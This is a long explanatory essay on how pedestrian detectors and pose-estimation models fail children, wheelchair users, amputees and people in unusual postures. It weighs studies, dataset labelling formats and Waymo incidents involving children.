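This history probably matters less for a car's brakes than for software that describes people, because the insults are mainly a danger to people whom a system describes as well as detects. Most engineers who start a detector from ImageNet use a reduced version with 1,000 categories, of which only three are people (a scuba diver, a groom and a baseball player). Caesar and colleagues found that a laser-based detector that started from ImageNet scored 44.9% overall, compared with 44.2% for one that started from random numbers. But a camera-based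 detector might depend more on ImageNet, and an effect on the detection of people with unusual bodies would hardly change an overall score.

ImageNet shows how a judgment can become data. A crowd worker who confirmed that a photograph showed a "loser" was following instructions, and a network trained on the result would learn that label in the same way as "bicycle", with nothing to mark it as a judgment rather than a fact.

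### What 1% of the pedestrians weigh

Once the labels exist, training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the labels. The overall loss is normally an average over all examples. Sorting the examples into groups gives the same average in another form:

overall loss = sum over all groups of (group's share of the examples × group's average loss)

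In a set with 990 typical pedestrians and 10 atypical ones, who might use crutches or have an unusual gait, the overall loss is 0.99 times the loss on the first group plus 0.01 times the loss on the second.

Detection rates combine in the same way. Suppose one model finds 95% of the typical pedestrians and 60% of the atypical ones, for an overall rate of 0.99 × 95 + 0.01 × 60 = 94.65%. A second model finds 95.7% of the typical pedestrians and none of the atypical ones, for an overall rate of 0.99 × 95.7 = 94.74%. The second model scores higher because typical pedestrians make up 99% of the total, so a gain of 0.7 percentage points on them outweighs a loss of 60 points on the atypical ones. Anyone who chooses by overall rate will therefore choose the model that never detects an atypical pedestrian.

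The proportions are realistic. In nuScenes, children make up about 0.94% of the boxes that count as pedestrians.

The example describes choosing between finished models better than it describes training, because training does not usually maximise the detection rate itself. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the score the network gives the right answer. A pedestrian with a score of 0.95 adds about 0.05 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.01 adds 4.6. If the 990 typical pedestrians all scored 0.95 and the ten others 0.01, the ten would account for almost half of the total loss, so training would keep adjusting the network to raise their scores. A large enough network may learn to find everybody in its training set, with no trade-off. It can still fail on new images, because it can memorise ten people without learning to recognise others like them.

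Engineers can also change the weights. In the example, counting each atypical pedestrian 1.2 times is enough to put the first model ahead. The best entries in the 2019 nuScenes detection contest all used importance sampling, which shows the network rare classes more often than they occur in the data. One camera-based system with it reached an average precision of 24.5% on bicycles, while a laser-based system without it reached 1.1%. Caesar and colleagues attribute only part of this gap to the sampling, because bicycles are also thin and reflect few laser pulses.

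But reweighting requires knowing who belongs to the rare group. Engineers who use nuScenes can give extra weight to children, because annotators labelled them, but not to people with an unusual gait, who appear in the data as ordinary adults.

### The wheelchair that moved backwards

The best-known story about rare pedestrians and training data comes from Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto. In *We Count*, a talk from the time of the COVID-19 pandemic, she recalls testing models in 2015 that were meant to guide automated vehicles through intersections. She presented them with a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards, "effectively but very erratically". All the models would have driven on and run the friend over. The developers told Treviranus to come back once the models had been trained on more data about people in wheelchairs.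 When she did, the models would again have driven on, this time "with greater confidence".

The story of these tests is an anecdote about models from 2015. No protocol or data appear to be public, and the talk does not name the developers or explain how many models there were, what they received as input, or how they expressed confidence. *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (Treviranus, 2017), an earlier article, discusses the same danger without mentioning the tests. It describes a friend, Adam, who has cerebral palsy and pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet, faster than most pedestrians walk. The friend in the talk is a woman, so they may be two people, or Treviranus may have changed a detail for privacy.

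Treviranus's explanation, which is plausible, is that the data led the models to predict with confidence that people in wheelchairs move forward. If so, the models could have recognised the friend as a person in a wheelchair but wrongly predicted where she would go.

A simple estimate shows how more data could have made this worse. Suppose a model is estimating what share of wheelchair users move in the direction they face, and starts by treating every share as equally likely. After n examples, all moving forward, the standard estimate of the chance that the next person will do the same is (n + 1) / (n + 2). That is 75% after two people and 99% after 98. The second figure describes wheelchair users in general better, but both predictions are wrong for the friend, and the second leaves only a 1% chance of movement in any other direction, down from 25%.

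Heading is a common input for such predictions. Sun and colleagues built it into one of their scores because they consider it critical for tracking and for predicting behaviour. But when someone travels backwards, an accurate heading points away from where they are going.

A car that can measure a person's movement, though, does not have to infer it from their type or posture. When Caesar and colleagues gave a detector ten laser sweeps covering half a second instead of a single sweep, the average error in its speed estimates fell from 1.21 metres per second, nearly an adult's walking speed, to 0.30. A system given several sweeps should be able to detect that a wheelchair is rolling backwards, provided its predictions rely more on the measurement than on how wheelchair users usually move. An erratic path would still be hard to predict.

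The story changed when others repeated it. Moura (2022), in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, a policy brief for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, presents it as anecdotal evidence about pedestrian detection and writes that the system "failed to recognize her as a person". Treviranus did not say this in her talk. Her version also fits the second test better, because more pictures of wheelchair users should have helped a model that had failed to recognise one.

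### Outliers

Treviranus generalizes from the story by asking her audience to imagine everyone's needs plotted as points, with about 80% packed into the middle and the rest scattered over a much larger space around it. Predictions are accurate in the middle and get worse with distance from it. In the 2017 article she adds that data scientists "clean" their data by removing outliers as noise, and that people with disabilities are often those outliers.

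nuScenes partly supports her argument. The dataset includes scenes chosen by hand for rare objects and dangerous situations, but its benchmark excludes the rare categories.

She also argues that the usual test for bias, which compares how a system treats different groups, doesn't work well for disability, because people with disabilities share no characteristic that would show up in data, apart from their distance from the average. Whittaker, Alper and colleagues (2019) similarly write in *Disability, Bias, and AI* that even people with the "same" disability can have very different experiences. A dataset with a wheelchair label would group Adam with people who move nothing like him, so the detection rate for that group could be excellent while he was still in danger.

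In the 2023 conference abstract *Outlier bias*, the geographer Shiloh Deitz uses the term "outlier bias" for this kind of error. Bias normally means a systematic error that affects a group consistently. Deitz's term refers to harm from non-systematic error, which arises because a model can't deal with context, individuality and exceptions. The evidence concerns curb ramps rather than people. Deitz used two models to find ramps in nine urban areas of the United States. The better one was 88% accurate, and only some of the variation between places was predictable. Detectors could plausibly fail people in the same irregular way, but a study of curb ramps can't establish that.

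Treviranus's experiment, which she calls the "lawnmower of justice", removes many of the most typical examples from the data so that a model has to learn more from the unusual ones. In the earlier example, keeping only 90 of the 990 typical pedestrians would raise the share of atypical ones from 1% to 10%. She reports that systems built this way handle unexpected cases better, but describes the model as very early and gives no figures. Discarding 900 typical pedestrians could also make a detector worse at recognising typical pedestrians.

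### When more data helps

The developers' advice to Treviranus to wait for more data is sound for people who are correctly labelled but rare. Suppose the ten atypical pedestrians become 100 and the two models keep their detection rates. The model that finds 60% of the atypical pedestrians would then have an overall rate of 91.8%, and the one that finds none would have 86.9%. The difference would be visible in the overall rate, and a detector would have far more examples to learn from. Children in nuScenes are in this position because they count as pedestrians but are few in number.

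More images don't help people whom a scoring cut-off excludes, except perhaps by accident. If the test still leaves out every child who appears smaller than 50 pixels, researchers won't notice whether the extra images have helped.

More data can harm people whom the annotation rule or the class mapping puts in the background. Each new photograph of a wheelchair user under the void label is another example of where the detector should report nobody. Changing the mapping takes a few lines of code, and new photographs would help only after that change.

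Whether more data helps Adam depends on whose data the developers add. Data from another thousand wheelchair users who roll forward would make a detector better at finding him, but could also increase a prediction model's confidence that he will move forward, when he actually travels backwards. Recordings of people who travel backwards would help with both, but there may be very few of them, and some people move in a way that nobody else does.

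## Children, short people and unusual postures

An annotator can usually tell a child from an adult in a street photograph, so children are easier to study than someone who moves like Adam. Researchers can add an age label to each box in an existing set of test images, then count how many children and how many adults a detector misses.

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, did this with the INRIA images. Working alone, he marked each person in the test set as a child (from birth to puberty) or an adult, and as male or female. He then compared the results of 33 detection methods. Twenty-seven of them missed children more often than adults, including all of the 24 most accurate. Averaged over those 24, the miss rate for children was 1.4 times the rate for adults, a gap of about 7 percentage points. (The paper prints "0.07 percentage points", evidently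 a fraction with the wrong unit.)

The agreement among the 24 methods is weaker evidence because they were all tested on the same few children. Only about 41 of the 589 boxes (7%) contained children, so each child accounts for roughly 2.4 percentage points, and the whole gap amounts to about three children. If a few of those children were bending down or half turned away, that could have worsened all 24 results.

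*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), later retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran a much larger test. It used 8,311 images from driving datasets. Two annotators independently labelled the people in them by age and gender, and an arbitrator settled disagreements, giving 19,524 adults and 591 children. The test covered eight pretrained detectors, four for general objects and four built for pedestrians. In the latest version of the paper, the detectors missed an average of 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults, a gap of 20.14 points. All eight missed a significantly higher proportion of children than adults.

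A detector can have a larger relative gap between adults and children and still miss fewer children. Faster R-CNN missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children, about five times the adult rate. PRNet missed 44% of adults and 61% of children, only 1.4 times the adult rate, but Faster R-CNN would still be the better choice for detecting children. Brandão noticed the same pattern in his data, where the most accurate method missed children almost twice as often as adults but found more children than the next-best method.

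The detectors in the larger study missed a larger share of both children and adults in the dark. At night they missed 63.20% of the children and 37.72% of the adults. The gap was 25.48 percentage points at night and 22.45 by day, both wider than the overall gap of 20.14. The published rates imply that about a quarter of the adults but only an eighth of the children appear in night images. Darkness therefore raises the adults' overall miss rate more than the children's, and the overall figure understates the gap.

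The average gap between the miss rates for children and adults was about as wide in rain (21.57 percentage points) as in dry weather (21.28). Three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors no longer missed significantly more children in rain, but there were too few children to establish the gap for each detector. The children's miss rates in rain are all multiples of 5%, which fits a group of only 20.

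### The skin-tone gap that disappeared

The study became known partly for its result on skin tone. A press release, King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), announced that detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for people with light skin. It cited the larger number of light-skinned people in the main training collections as a major cause. The press release's figures come from the first version of the paper, and the skin-tone figure does not appear in the latest version.

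| Gap in miss rate, in percentage points | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Children over adults | 19.67 | 20.14 |
| Women over men | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| Dark skin over light skin | 7.52 | −0.44 |

The minus sign means that the detectors now miss light-skinned pedestrians slightly more often.

The original gap came from two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. In the first version, each missed 38.78% of dark-skinned pedestrians but only about 10% of light-skinned ones. The average gap across the other six was about a quarter of a percentage point. In the latest version, the gap for YOLOX and RetinaNet is also gone. YOLOX's miss rate for dark-skinned pedestrians at night, for example, fell from 57.76% to 2.52%.

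The team downloaded the detectors already trained, so improved models can't explain a change of that size. The four pedestrian-specific detectors have identical miss rates for children in both versions, while all four general-purpose detectors have new rates. The most likely explanation is an error in how the team first ran or scored the general-purpose detectors. The new figures also moved the age gap by half a point, because these detectors now miss fewer children and fewer adults.

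Skin tone may still make a difference. All the skin-tone labels come from one dataset, BDD100k, and cover 789 people with dark skin. The night-time percentages are consistent with a group of about 119 people, so one person changes the rate by almost a percentage point. Khoshkdahan and colleagues report that an earlier study of the same dataset, by Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), found precision 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in low light. This evidence makes a large gap unlikely in the detectors tested, but a small one in the dark remains possible. The evidence for the age gap is much stronger, because the gap remained after the correction and appeared in four datasets.

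### Closed legs and straight arms

A body's outline also changes with posture. Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied this using 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. There were too many to sort by hand, so a program classified their postures from the angles between keypoints. With a cut-off of 0.25, the eight detectors missed 22.47% of all pedestrians on average, and they missed some groups considerably more often than others.

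| Missed more often | Compared with | Extra misses, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle, knee or hip hidden | same joint visible | 21.1 |
| Wrist, elbow or shoulder hidden | same joint visible | 12.2 |
| Eye, ear or nose hidden | same joint visible | 4.7 |
| Legs straight and together | legs apart or knee bent | 6.8 |
| Elbows straight | an elbow bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side | seen from behind | 6.3 |
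| Seen from the side | seen from the front | 3.0 |

Hidden legs affect pedestrian detection most, and the typical case is someone standing behind a parked car. An obstacle that hides an adult to the hip may leave only the top of a small child's head visible. Side views and legs held together have smaller effects, but a pedestrian seen from the side is often crossing in front of the car, and one with legs together is often waiting to cross.

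The most surprising result is that the detectors missed pedestrians with straight elbows more often than those with bent ones, although three quarters of the pedestrians had straight elbows. The detectors were also best at finding people seen from behind, the rarest of the three views. Both results go against the idea that detectors miss whatever is rare. These proportions come from the test images, and the detectors learned from other collections, but straight arms can hardly be rare in any set of street scenes. Bent elbows may help detection by giving the body a more distinctive outline.

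Better detectors had smaller posture gaps. Cascade R-CNN, which missed 5.63% of pedestrians at the same cut-off, had the smallest. This pattern did not hold for children. The Cascade R-CNN model that Li and colleagues tested missed about 5% of adults but 27% of children, a wider gap than any of their pedestrian-specific detectors had.

### Small in the image, or rare in training

Brandão suggested several reasons why detectors miss children. Children are smaller, and detectors are known to do badly on small bounding boxes. They are less common in photographs because there are fewer children than adults (18% of France's population was under 15) and because they are in school during working hours. They also move in more varied ways, such as running, playing and bending down to pick things up.

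Li and colleagues favour size as the explanation. They found that children have smaller bounding boxes than adults, and that missed pedestrians have smaller boxes than detected ones. This makes size a plausible cause, but it does not show how much of the 20-point gap size explains. The team excluded anyone under 50 pixels tall, the usual scoring cut-off, but this does not make the remaining children as large as the remaining adults.

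What would settle it is a comparison of children and adults of the same height in pixels. Suppose that 80% of the children in a test are small in the image, but only 40% of the adults. A detector misses 35% of small adults and 10% of large ones, and 45% of small children and 20% of large ones. Its overall miss rates are then:

adults: 0.4 × 35 + 0.6 × 10 = 20%

children: 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 20 = 40%

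If the detector missed children at the same rate as adults of equal size, the children's rate would be 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 10 = 30%. Size would account for 10 of the 20 percentage points between children and adults, and something else about children would account for the other 10. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates in countries with different age structures. Li and colleagues have released their age labels, so others could make this calculation with real figures.

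Khoshkdahan and colleagues made a simpler check of this kind for posture by repeating their analysis with only pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall, about half the total. The legs-together gap changed by 0.11 points, so the posture gaps are not an effect of size. The INRIA images provide limited evidence about children, because their annotators marked only people more than 100 pixels tall. The gap for children in those images was about 7 points for the best methods, much narrower than 20. Size may well explain the difference, though the two studies also used different detectors and kinds of street scene.

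If a detector still misses children more often than adults after the two groups are matched for size, the cause could be the scarcity of children in the training data, or children's proportions and movements. Isolating the effect of scarcity would require training the same detector several times and running the same test on each version. The training sets would have the same number of people and the same spread of sizes, but different shares of children. If the detector missed fewer children as their share rose, scarcity would be part of the cause.

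Li and colleagues kept all the children in the test images, randomly reduced the adults to 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of their number, and found that the gap in miss rates between children and adults persisted. They ran the same detectors on the same children each time, so the children's miss rate is identical in all four rounds. The analysis rules out the possibility that the number of adults in the test distorted the comparison, but it does not show whether more children in the training images would help.

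Some indirect evidence suggests that training images matter. In Brandão's comparison, the gap averaged 4 points for methods trained on INRIA alone and 10 for those trained on INRIA or Caltech images, although the methods also differed in other ways. Khoshkdahan and colleagues came closer to an experiment by further training one general-purpose detector on the CityPersons street scenes. At the strictest cut-off, its legs-together gap fell from 12.6 points to 6.8. At the 0.25 cut-off, the extra misses caused by a hidden left ankle fell from 32.7 points to 20.9. But the new images changed many things at once, and nobody measured the effect on children.

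Size probably explains a good part of the children's gap, but the share due to the scarcity of children in training data is unknown. The cause also matters for short adults, including people with dwarfism, whose results both age studies average with those of other adults. If detectors miss children because they appear small in the image, an adult 1.2 metres tall faces the same risk as a child of that height, and training on more pictures of children might help both. Those pictures would do less for an adult whose proportions differ from a child's if the problem is that the training data contain too few bodies with a child's proportions.

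The closest thing to a test of short adults is the comparison of women with men, who are about 7% taller on average. By day, the detectors generally showed no significant difference. At night, six of the eight missed women significantly more often than men. Height alone can't explain this, since the height difference is the same by day. But a 7% difference is too small to reveal much about how the detectors handle someone two thirds as tall as the average man.

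### Lying, crouching and stooping

A detector might perform well on every group described so far and still miss people who have fallen, because the posture categories do not separate them out. Someone crouching has bent knees, so the leg rule groups them with people walking, who make up most of the 61% in that category. Even a very high miss rate for crouching people would hardly change the category's average.

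The usual test's height limit can also exclude people lying on the ground. A body lying across the road is perhaps 40 centimetres high. By the approximate formula for Caltech's camera, it reaches 50 pixels only at 8 metres, which a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers in about half a second.

Old age has received even less attention in these comparisons, because people of 20 and 90 are both counted as adults. A stooped back shortens a person's outline and moves the head forward. Researchers could use the keypoints for the shoulders and hips to sort pedestrians by the angle of the back, much as Khoshkdahan and colleagues sorted them by the knees. Few people in the collection probably stoop, but among almost 195,000 there might be enough to give a reliable figure.

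### From a test image to a moving car

All these numbers come from research detectors tested on single photographs. Jie Zhang, who worked on the larger age study, said in the King's College London release that car manufacturers do not publish their software but usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" that commercial cars have the same problems. Her suspicion is reasonable, but her team tested no cars, so the evidence does not support that much certainty.

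Brandão expected the bias in real accidents to differ from his results, because driverless cars commonly use lidar, as Waymo's do, and get many images of the same pedestrian as they approach. Lidar could still disadvantage children, who reflect fewer laser pulses than adults, and Brandão called for separate tests of it.

Repeated images help only if the detector does not keep missing the same people. If misses were independent from image to image and occurred at the average rates above, a detector would miss a child in five consecutive images 1.6% of the time (0.4389⁵) and an adult 0.08% of the time. The gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to about 1.5, but the child would become about 20 times as likely as the adult to be missed. Real cases probably lie between independent misses and permanent ones. A child probably becomes easier to detect as the car gets closer, but there is then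 less time to brake.

Crash statistics measure the outcome directly, but they have the same problem as average detection rates. A Waymo spokesperson claimed 12 times fewer pedestrian-injury crashes than human benchmarks, according to The Independent's *Waymo hits child near California elementary school*. That figure covers pedestrians of all ages, so it could be correct even if the record with children is worse.

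### Two children in California

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car without a safety driver hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The child had run into the street from behind a tall, double-parked SUV during morning drop-off. *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the child stood up, walked to the sidewalk and had minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact.

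The crash is only superficially similar to the failures described in the research on missed children. Waymo told reporters that its system detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge from behind the SUV. The hard braking supports the company's claim, since the car must have detected something in its path. Until then the SUV hid the child, so training the detector on better images would not have helped.

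By a rough calculation, the car needed only another half-metre to stop completely. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 7 metres per second every second, so going from 17 to 6 miles per hour takes 3.6 metres and 0.7 seconds. At 17 miles per hour, the car covers half a metre in about 0.07 seconds, which is less than the interval between two images from SMIRK's camera, so a single missed frame could have mattered. The car would also have stopped in time if it had begun braking at 15 miles per hour.

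The speed is therefore at least as interesting as the detection. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* lists among its questions whether the car obeyed the speed limit and showed the caution expected near a school. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo cites a model it describes as peer-reviewed to argue that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. An impact at 6 miles per hour has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14, so this would be a real advantage. But the comparison is with a driver "in this same situation", and a careful human might have slowed down before reaching the SUV.

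Waymo's cars have also had trouble with the rule against passing stopped school buses. The rule applies even when no child is visible, because one may be about to step out. The Independent reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, confirmed 24 alleged cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses.

The other incident involved both a small body and an unusual posture. On 28 August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing a street in San Francisco with her father. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell* (Maxwell, 2026) relays a San Francisco Chronicle report in which the father says a Waymo car stopped within 13 feet (4 metres) of her and nearly ran her over. Waymo says the car would not have hit her.

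Both accounts could be true, since a car can stop as planned and still terrify a parent. Neither account shows what the car detected. It may have tracked the girl from the moment she stepped into the crosswalk and kept tracking her when she fell. It may have stopped for her father, or for an obstacle that it never classified as a person. Only the car's records could show which happened, and whether the software still labelled her a pedestrian once she was on the ground.

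## Missing limbs, prostheses and wheelchairs

A detector can draw a good box around a person with one arm, but pose estimation depends much more on the kind of body its designers had in mind. The usual list of 17 keypoints, which comes from COCO, consists of the nose and both eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. A person whose left arm ends above the elbow has 15 of them.

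### The 17-point body

COCO-style labels give each keypoint a horizontal position, a vertical position and a visibility code. Annotators enter 2 for a visible joint, 1 for a hidden joint whose position they can work out, and 0 for a joint they do not label. A wrist outside the photograph and a wrist that does not exist both get a 0. Training normally skips joints marked 0, so the model never gets an example of a missing wrist. It learns where wrists usually are and predicts positions for two wrists on every person.

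*InclusiveVidPose* (Du, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of errors that ViTPose, a widely used pose program trained on COCO, makes on people with prostheses or limb differences. It marked a natural ankle on a prosthetic leg. It put a left wrist on the torso of a person with a residual limb. For someone whose thighs differ greatly in length, it placed the right knee halfway between hip and ankle, where the leg doesn't bend. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

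Clinical researchers ran into the problem earlier, because they use pose estimation to study how patients walk. *PosePipe* (2022), a paper on software for this purpose, reports failures mainly on people whose limbs do not resemble an intact limb, especially those with amputations close to the trunk or on both sides. *Diffusion Models Enable Zero-Shot Pose Estimation for Lower-Limb Prosthetic Users* (2023) reports that position errors from an older program, OpenPose, were about twice as large on the prosthetic leg as on the intact one. Comparing two legs in the same videos rules out lighting and image quality as explanations. But the prosthesis was on the right in every video, so the camera's position could account for some of the difference.

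The remedy in that paper changes the picture, not the pose program. An image generator repaints the prosthesis as an ordinary leg, and the program then looks for joints on the repainted leg. This greatly reduced errors on the prosthetic side. The method is useful for clinics measuring the angle of a prosthetic ankle, but it works by removing the difference between the patient's body and the standard one.

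### A score that ignores invented joints

The standard way of scoring pose programs hides much of the problem. For each labelled joint, the program earns a mark between 0 and 1, which falls as the predicted position gets further from the true one. The score for a person, called object keypoint similarity (OKS), is the average of these marks:

OKS = sum over labelled joints of exp(−d² / 2s²κ²) / number of labelled joints

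Here d is the distance between the two positions, s is the size of the person in the image, and κ is a tolerance that is larger for joints that are hard to locate precisely, such as hips. The person whose left arm ends above the elbow has 15 labelled joints. If the program places all 15 perfectly but also adds a left elbow and wrist, it still scores 15/15, or 1, because the formula counts only labelled joints.

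In *LDPose*, Ying, Du and colleagues changed both the list of keypoints and the score. They added eight keypoints for the ends of residual limbs, one above and one below each elbow and knee. Their score gives a joint zero if the program also predicts a joint that cannot exist alongside it, such as a natural knee on a leg that ends at mid-thigh. In the example there are now 16 labelled points, and a program that finds them all but also predicts an elbow that isn't there scores 15/16, or 0.94.

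After training on the new dataset, a small version of a program called RTMPose had an average precision of 77.1 under the COCO score and 61.8 under the new one. When Ying and colleagues added a term to the training loss that discourages impossible combinations of joints, the new score rose to 69.5 and the COCO score fell to 72.0. Across the seven models they trained, the added term raised the new score for all seven and lowered the COCO score for six. Anyone choosing between versions with and without the term by their COCO scores would usually have picked the one that handles missing limbs worse.

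According to its supplement, *LDPose* (2025) started with 350,000 images and 335 Paralympic videos, and kept about 10,000 images from search engines and 18,000 video frames. Experts who classify para-athletes for competition supervised the labelling, and reviewers discarded pictures with severe blur, crowded backgrounds or heavily overlapping bodies. It was by far the largest set of such photographs up to that point, with people aged from about 5 to 90, but most of it shows athletes on tracks and in pools. Someone in a winter coat on a dark pavement would look very different, so the LDPose results are weak evidence of how well a program would do there.

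### Hidden or absent

In a single photograph, an arm held behind the back can look the same as a missing arm. Du and colleagues therefore used video, which can show whether the arm is there when the person turns. Their dataset has 327,000 frames from 313 videos of 398 people. For each person, two annotators and a para-athletics classifier first agreed on which of the 25 keypoints the body has, and annotators then used that list to label every frame. A car or robot that tracks someone over time could in principle also determine once which keypoints the person has, instead of estimating this again in each frame.

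Just over half of the people in the videos wear a prosthesis, but the eight added keypoints mark only anatomy. The person's outline includes a prosthetic leg, and a note on each frame records which limb has a device, but the device has no keypoints, so the skeleton of a sprinter on a running blade stops at the end of the residual limb, above the ground.

*ProGait* (2025), by contrast, labels a mechanical knee as a knee and a mechanical ankle as an ankle. Its 412 video clips show four people with above-knee amputations trying out newly fitted prosthetic legs. The labels suit devices built to resemble a leg, but a running blade has no ankle, so an annotator would have to invent one. A model trained on these labels also cannot learn to distinguish a prosthesis from a natural leg, and four people cannot represent the range of devices in use.

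### Removing a limb from a 3D body

Some programs estimate the whole surface of the body in three dimensions, not just its joints. Most fit a standard digital body called SMPL to the photograph. This body always has two arms and two legs. It has 24 joints, each dependent on the one above it, and a surface made of 6,890 points.

*AJAHR* (Cho, Choi and Choi, 2025) shortens a limb without rebuilding this body. It sets the rotation values of the amputated joint, and of every joint below it, to zero, so the surface points that belong to those joints collapse into one place and that part of the limb disappears. A classifier labels each arm and leg as intact or as one of three types of amputation. The program then uses one of two sets of stored poses, one learned from amputees and non-amputees together and the other from non-amputees alone.

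In use, the classifier receives the photograph and joint positions from ViTPose. Du and colleagues showed ViTPose marking an ankle that did not exist, so a false joint could mislead the classifier too.

The supplement to *ResiHMR* (2026), which presents a competing method, makes the more basic objection that AJAHR lets a limb end only at a joint, whereas real amputations usually leave part of the thigh, shin or forearm. In one photograph from the AJAHR paper, the reconstructed body has nothing below the left knee, though other pictures of the same person show a residual limb there. AJAHR's code was not public, so ResiHMR's comparison rests on this one image, but the limitation follows directly from how AJAHR works. ResiHMR lets a limb end anywhere along its length and closes it with a smooth, rounded surface. The shape of that surface is partly a guess, because there was no 3D data on real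 residual limbs to learn from.

For a robot that has to avoid touching people, inventing a limb is probably the less dangerous mistake. If the robot's model of a person includes a forearm that isn't there, the robot keeps clear of empty air. If the model stops at the knee and the person's leg does not, the robot may move into space that the leg occupies. (Neither method was designed for robot safety, and a cautious designer would add a margin around any reconstructed body.)

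### Biological, prosthetic or absent

*Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most complete format so far. Its dataset, ProPose, adds heels, toes and fingertips to the 25 points of LDPose, for a total of 31. Annotators give each limb joint a type: biological, prosthetic or absent. An absent joint has no position but is coded as "visible", because anyone looking at the picture can see that it is missing. A model trained on these labels can therefore learn that a wrist is missing, which COCO labels cannot express.

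Each joint has its own type, so one arm can combine all three. A person with a prosthetic hand might have a biological shoulder, an absent wrist and prosthetic fingertips. Annotators can also fit a running blade into the skeleton by marking its tip as a prosthetic toe and the ankle as absent.

When the team applied the new types to the LDPose images, it found that only 0.19% of the labelled elbows were prosthetic. A web search produced just 1,807 new photographs. Qi and colleagues set aside 437 of them for testing and used a Google image editor, Nano Banana, to make variations of the other 1,370 by extending close-ups into full bodies and changing people's poses. Reviewers threw out about 62% of the results and kept 9,558 images. The share of prosthetic elbows rose from 0.19% to 5.81%, and the share of prosthetic wrists from 1.00% to 8.63%.

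According to the paper's abstract, accuracy on rare prosthetic joints improved by 2% to 6%. This range matches the gaps between training methods for the largest model, which correctly identified 91.7% of prosthetic joints with the full method and 89.7% and 85.7% with two simpler ones. The synthetic images made a larger difference for some joints. The table shows how often a mid-sized model recognised a prosthetic joint as prosthetic.

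| Prosthetic joint | Real images only | With synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Elbow | 30.2% | 50.4% |
| Wrist | 55.6% | 70.2% |
| Fingertip | 32.4% | 40.0% |
| Knee | 50.5% | 56.6% |

The test photographs contain 129 prosthetic elbows, so the 20-point gain for elbows amounts to 26 joints. The model still misidentified the type of half the prosthetic elbows. Its accuracy in placing joints hardly changed, which makes sense because the new images mostly trained it to identify joint types.

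With the full training method, the best model recognised 85.9% of absent joints, so it treated about one in seven as present. The smallest model recognised only 27.7%. A robot or car may need a small model for its speed.

### Disabled people made from non-disabled ones

Researchers use synthetic images because few real ones exist. Cho and colleagues cite a survey of 704 public datasets, none of which included people with disabilities doing sports or everyday tasks. Collecting real images also raises questions of privacy and safety that generated images largely avoid.

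To train AJAHR, Cho and colleagues generated more than a million pictures of amputees by taking poses common in datasets of non-amputees, removing a hand, forearm, arm, foot or leg, and pasting each figure onto one of about 4,000 backgrounds. The supplement to *ResiHMR* stresses that a residual limb bears weight and affects balance, posture and how the rest of the body moves. Figures posed as if a missing leg were still there teach a model what an amputation looks like, but probably little about how amputees stand and walk.

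*WheelPose* (Huang, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2024) took a similar approach to wheelchairs, using a rendering engine to create images of wheelchair users whose chairs partly hide their bodies. Qi and colleagues object that rendered figures often look too different from photographs for a model's training on them to carry over fully to real images, which was one reason they edited photographs of real prosthesis users.

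Image editors also have trouble with unusual bodies. Qi and colleagues asked six of them to change the pose in 100 images each. The best produced 80 usable pictures. The two worst preserved the prosthesis or residual limb in only 28 and 20 cases, so they would have damaged the feature that the dataset was supposed to teach. Image tools are improving quickly, though. A year earlier, Cho and colleagues had judged that image generators could not yet produce enough good pictures of amputees.

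### Wheelchairs, walkers and canes

Most wheelchair users have all 17 joints, but the chair often hides some of them. Hidden lower-body joints were the largest source of extra misses in the posture study described earlier. A related problem affects indoor robots that rely on a laser scanning a flat slice of the room near the floor. In that slice, a standing person appears as two small curves, one for each leg, while a wheelchair appears as a very different shape.

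Beyer, Hermans and Leibe (2016) trained a detector called DROW to find wheelchairs and walkers in scans of this kind. A year later, Vasquez, Kollmitz and colleagues at the University of Freiburg published a system for a hospital robot that used a depth camera to sort people into five categories: pedestrians, people with crutches, people with walkers, people in wheelchairs, and people in wheelchairs pushed by someone else. The system was meant to identify people who might need more care or a different kind of help.

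Outdoor work came later. X-World (2021) is a simulated street environment in which some pedestrians use wheelchairs or canes. Ni, Kuehnel and Jiang (2025) trained a detector on thermal images so that traffic lights could give people with walking difficulties more time to cross.

The most detailed outdoor test uses PMMA, the dataset behind the confusion matrices mentioned earlier. Liu and colleagues mounted a camera four metres up a streetlight pole in a Montreal parking lot and filmed volunteers with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. Annotators labelled more than 28,000 images with nine categories of pedestrian. The team then fine-tuned seven detectors, all pretrained on COCO, on PMMA. The table gives average precision in per cent, averaged over several IoU cut-offs.

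| Category | Mean of seven detectors | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user and pusher, as a group | 63.4 | 74.4 |
| Wheelchair user moving alone | 56.4 | 72.2 |
| Wheelchair user with a pusher | 53.9 | 70.8 |
| Person pushing an occupied wheelchair | 48.1 | 59.9 |
| Walker user, resting | 45.8 | 53.9 |
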